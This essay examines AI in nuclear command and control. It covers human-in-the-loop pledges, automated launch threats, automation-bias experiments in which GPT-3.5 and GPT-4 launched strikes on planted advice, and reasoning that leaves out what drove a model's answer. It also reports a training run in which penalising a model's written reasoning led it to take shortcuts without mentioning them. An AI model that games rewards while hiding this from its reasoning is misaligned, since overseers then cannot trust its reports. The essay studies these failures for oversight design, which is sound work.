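The promise of human involvement in "informing" a decision could be met by an analyst who skims an AI-written summary and forwards it. The promise also covers only actions "critical" to informing a decision, so it may not apply to routine work such as translating a foreign ministry's announcement.

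The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all accepted the idea of humans in the loop, but it was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), which summarised confidential talks among experts from the five states. By July 2026 there were still no agreed definitions, and the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Russia has objected to using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it, while Pakistan uses the phrase in its own statement.

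The pledges are also weak as commitments. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that an American-led declaration on military AI originally promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the current version omits that promise. Kimball also cites a nonbinding resolution of December 2025 in which the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI-assisted command systems under human control.

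### Why a state might want less human control

A government could have a strategic reason to break such a promise. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that an automated launch system can make a nuclear threat more credible. If starting a nuclear war would bring devastating retaliation, a leader who threatens to start one has every reason to back down, so the threat is hard to believe. A computer would not back down unless it were programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car to convince the other to swerve.

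The nearest historical case is the Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A human still made the final decision, although the system determined who had the authority to make it. Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz are concerned that a state could use automation to support aggression.

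The study tested the theory that automated nuclear threats work because people believe them. British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public considered a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat meant to keep NATO from helping. The threat was ambiguous, explicitly nuclear with humans in control, or explicitly nuclear with an automated launch system. Participants found explicit threats more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. The paper describes the evidence that automation added to these effects as "somewhat inconsistent". A later version of the study reports that MPs found automated threats more effective but not significantly more credible than other explicit threats, which fits poorly with the theory. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the result without this qualification.

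Participants also knew from the scenario that the system was automated, whereas a real adversary would have to rely on Russia's claim, because outsiders could not see whether an officer was able to switch the system off. The threats also had drawbacks for the side that made them. Members of the public became more supportive of military spending, and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, than after an ambiguous threat. Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for an adversary that might adopt such a system, but they do not recommend that any state adopt one.

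AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, by contrast, that militaries are not adopting AI for nuclear decisions and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over important decisions. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. This is a good reason to doubt that many leaders would automate launches in peacetime. It is much less reassuring about decision support, because a leader who keeps the authority to launch still depends on staff and their software for information.

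### How often reviewers accept bad advice

Review reduces errors only if people notice them and do not reject too many correct outputs. Let e be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and r the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject. The error rate after review is

E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r.

If a model is wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers catch only half its errors and reject 1% of its correct outputs, review raises the error rate to about 1.5%. In missile warning, rejecting a correct alert means dismissing a real attack.

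The main reason to expect reviewers to catch few model errors is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. An undergraduate thesis tested for this bias in 113 participants, in a situation like Petrov's in 1983. They considered five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. For each crisis, they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

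Some participants saw only the indicators. Others also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the researcher had controlled the assessment's content. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
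|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed badly in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

Advice that looked reliable more than tripled the launch rate, but the effect disappeared after one earlier failure. The percentages are consistent with 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people launching. With groups this small, the true increase from the first row to the second could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

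About two thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and nobody's life was at stake. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert, so the experiment cannot separate a bias towards machines from a general willingness to follow an adviser who has been right four times in a row. The distinction hardly matters for a warning centre, because staff would follow the bad advice either way. Real officers might be more careful than the participants because the stakes are high, or less careful after months of working with a system that has never failed.

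Studies of trained professionals find a similar pattern. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 45%.

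In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice, even though both groups had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

A second model may not be a better reviewer than a human. In the thesis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faced the same nuclear crises, ten times in each condition. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched without the AI assessment. When they received advice from an AI that had been reliable until then, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Both models are several generations old and current ones may resist bad advice better, but a staff would have to test this before using one model to check another.

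### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the model. Participants in the nuclear experiment had such evidence because the 25 indicators were on the screen. An officer whose AI system draws on thousands of reports cannot read them all, and may see only those the system selected. The officer would need direct access to the original sources and to someone who reads the language they are written in, much as American officers had independent sensors in 1979 and 1980.

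The evidence is of little use without time to examine it. Participants in the experiment had an average of about four seconds per indicator, even if they ignored the AI's assessment. Examining 25 indicators for 30 seconds each would take more than 12 minutes, and a president might have under ten. According to the Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, AI-enabled warfare will further shorten the time for human judgment, and commanders may receive menus of algorithm-generated options.

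New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* compares AI support with the present system rather than an ideal one. A president with only a few minutes to decide cannot weigh the options carefully. A tool that estimated the military effects and civilian deaths of each option might allow more care, even if the result were still worse than hours of expert advice. This is a reasonable argument for tools whose calculations experts can check before a crisis, such as estimates of blast damage around a known target. But a model's judgement of a rival leader's intentions during a crisis cannot be checked beforehand, so people would have to review it in the same few minutes.

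Reviewers also need to understand both the subject and the ways the software fails. Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task with AI advice. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, while those who knew a little more relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore leave officers overconfident in the tool. Letting them see it fail in training looks more promising, given the result for the group that had seen one bad failure, although that experiment did not test how long the lesson lasts.

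Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree with the model. Officers have a reason to pass on warnings they doubt, because they may be blamed for a catastrophe if they dismiss a true warning, whereas passing on a false one follows procedure. Pressure for speed, which preceded the strike on the school in Minab, also discourages disagreement. A command could make disagreement easier by letting officers mark an assessment "doubtful" without first proving it wrong, and by sending that mark up the chain of command with the assessment.

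### Whether the model's explanation helps

Reviewers who cannot examine all the evidence may turn to the model's written explanation, which is either the intermediate steps of a reasoning model or a justification written afterwards at a user's request. Neither is a record of the calculations that produced the answer.

In the nuclear experiment, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs with the AI assessment and in none of the ten without it, so the assessment almost certainly caused most of the launches. In five of the nine, the model's explanation cited the warning indicators as high-risk and did not give the assessment as a reason. An officer who read only one of those five explanations would have looked for the error in the warning indicators rather than in the assessment.

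In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions and selected the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in about 39%.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful to human reviewers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to earn a good score without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

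Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have concluded that its behaviour had improved. The case shows that reasoning can become cleaner while it becomes less informative. Some shortcuts went unmentioned even before the error. The written reasoning was still useful because it revealed other shortcuts, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes there. The penalty made certain sentences rarer, which is not evidence that the model set out to deceive anyone. The run did not involve military advice, so the percentages can't be applied to an intelligence summary. But a defence ministry that buys a model cannot discover such an error by reading the model's reasoning, and would need the developer's training records.

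Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining an AI system's recommendation made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct.

Explanations are more useful when they point the reviewer to evidence outside the model. An officer can check in a minute whether the second paragraph of this morning's report describes fuelling, but has nothing to look up if the explanation is only that the rival is preparing to attack. Staff can also test a stated reason by removing the evidence it cites. If the model attributes its high estimate to the fuelling report, they can delete the report and run the question again several times. If the estimate stays just as high, the report was not necessary for it, and the explanation was at best incomplete.

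### Making human control checkable

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, *Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if security agreements turn that principle into operational safeguards. Several proposals would do this in different ways.

Kimball wants "firebreaks" in command systems that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. States would not use AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war, and would report regularly on the AI in their command systems to a standing group of government experts. The physical separation is the easiest of these measures to verify, at least within a state's own forces, because engineers can inspect the hardware for a connection. It prevents a program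 from launching a weapon by itself, but it does not stop a false assessment from reaching the President through a person, which is the more likely route for an error in decision support.

A ban on AI in target selection would directly address AI advice, but it is hard to define what the ban should cover. For example, officers might choose every target by hand from a list that an AI system had already filtered.

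In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose going beyond pledges of oversight by setting a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. This would at least oblige states to say how much risk they accept. However, testers cannot demonstrate very low failure rates for a language model, and a deliberate launch in response to a false warning might not count as accidental. Saltini earlier proposed a moratorium on putting high-risk models, including LLMs, into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), with a scoring system to identify them. That would avoid the need to prove that the probability of an accidental launch is tiny, but states would have to agree on the scores, and the moratorium would not cover general models used in intelligence work outside NC3.

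The most serious objection to any international agreement is that rivals could not verify it. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot check software that way, and a state could replace an approved version minutes after an inspection. Few governments would let foreigners examine their nuclear command software anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats the difficulty of verification as a basic fact that policy has to accept.

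Perry World House considers some other obstacles to an agreement overstated. AI changes quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement would not become outdated within months. Companies' involvement could even help. Their testing standards are partly public, so governments can refer to them without revealing secret programmes, which makes an agreement easier to write than to enforce.

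A government can measure how well human review works in its own forces without waiting for an agreement. It can start with records of how often staff reject a model's output, which take little effort to keep. Suppose testers have found that a model makes a serious error in 1% of its summaries, and analysts have approved 1,000 in a row without a correction. The chance that all 1,000 were free of serious errors is about 1 in 23,000, so the analysts have almost certainly missed at least one.

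Planting errors gives a more direct measure of how often analysts catch them. If supervisors insert 60 false statements into summaries over a year and analysts catch 54, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with an uncertainty range of about 80% to 95%. Supervisors should also include surprising but true statements to measure how often analysts wrongly reject them. Test material can be mistaken for real information, as NORAD discovered in 1979 when a simulated attack entered its live warning display. Running the exercise on a separate system would prevent that, but analysts would then know they were being tested and might check more carefully than usual.
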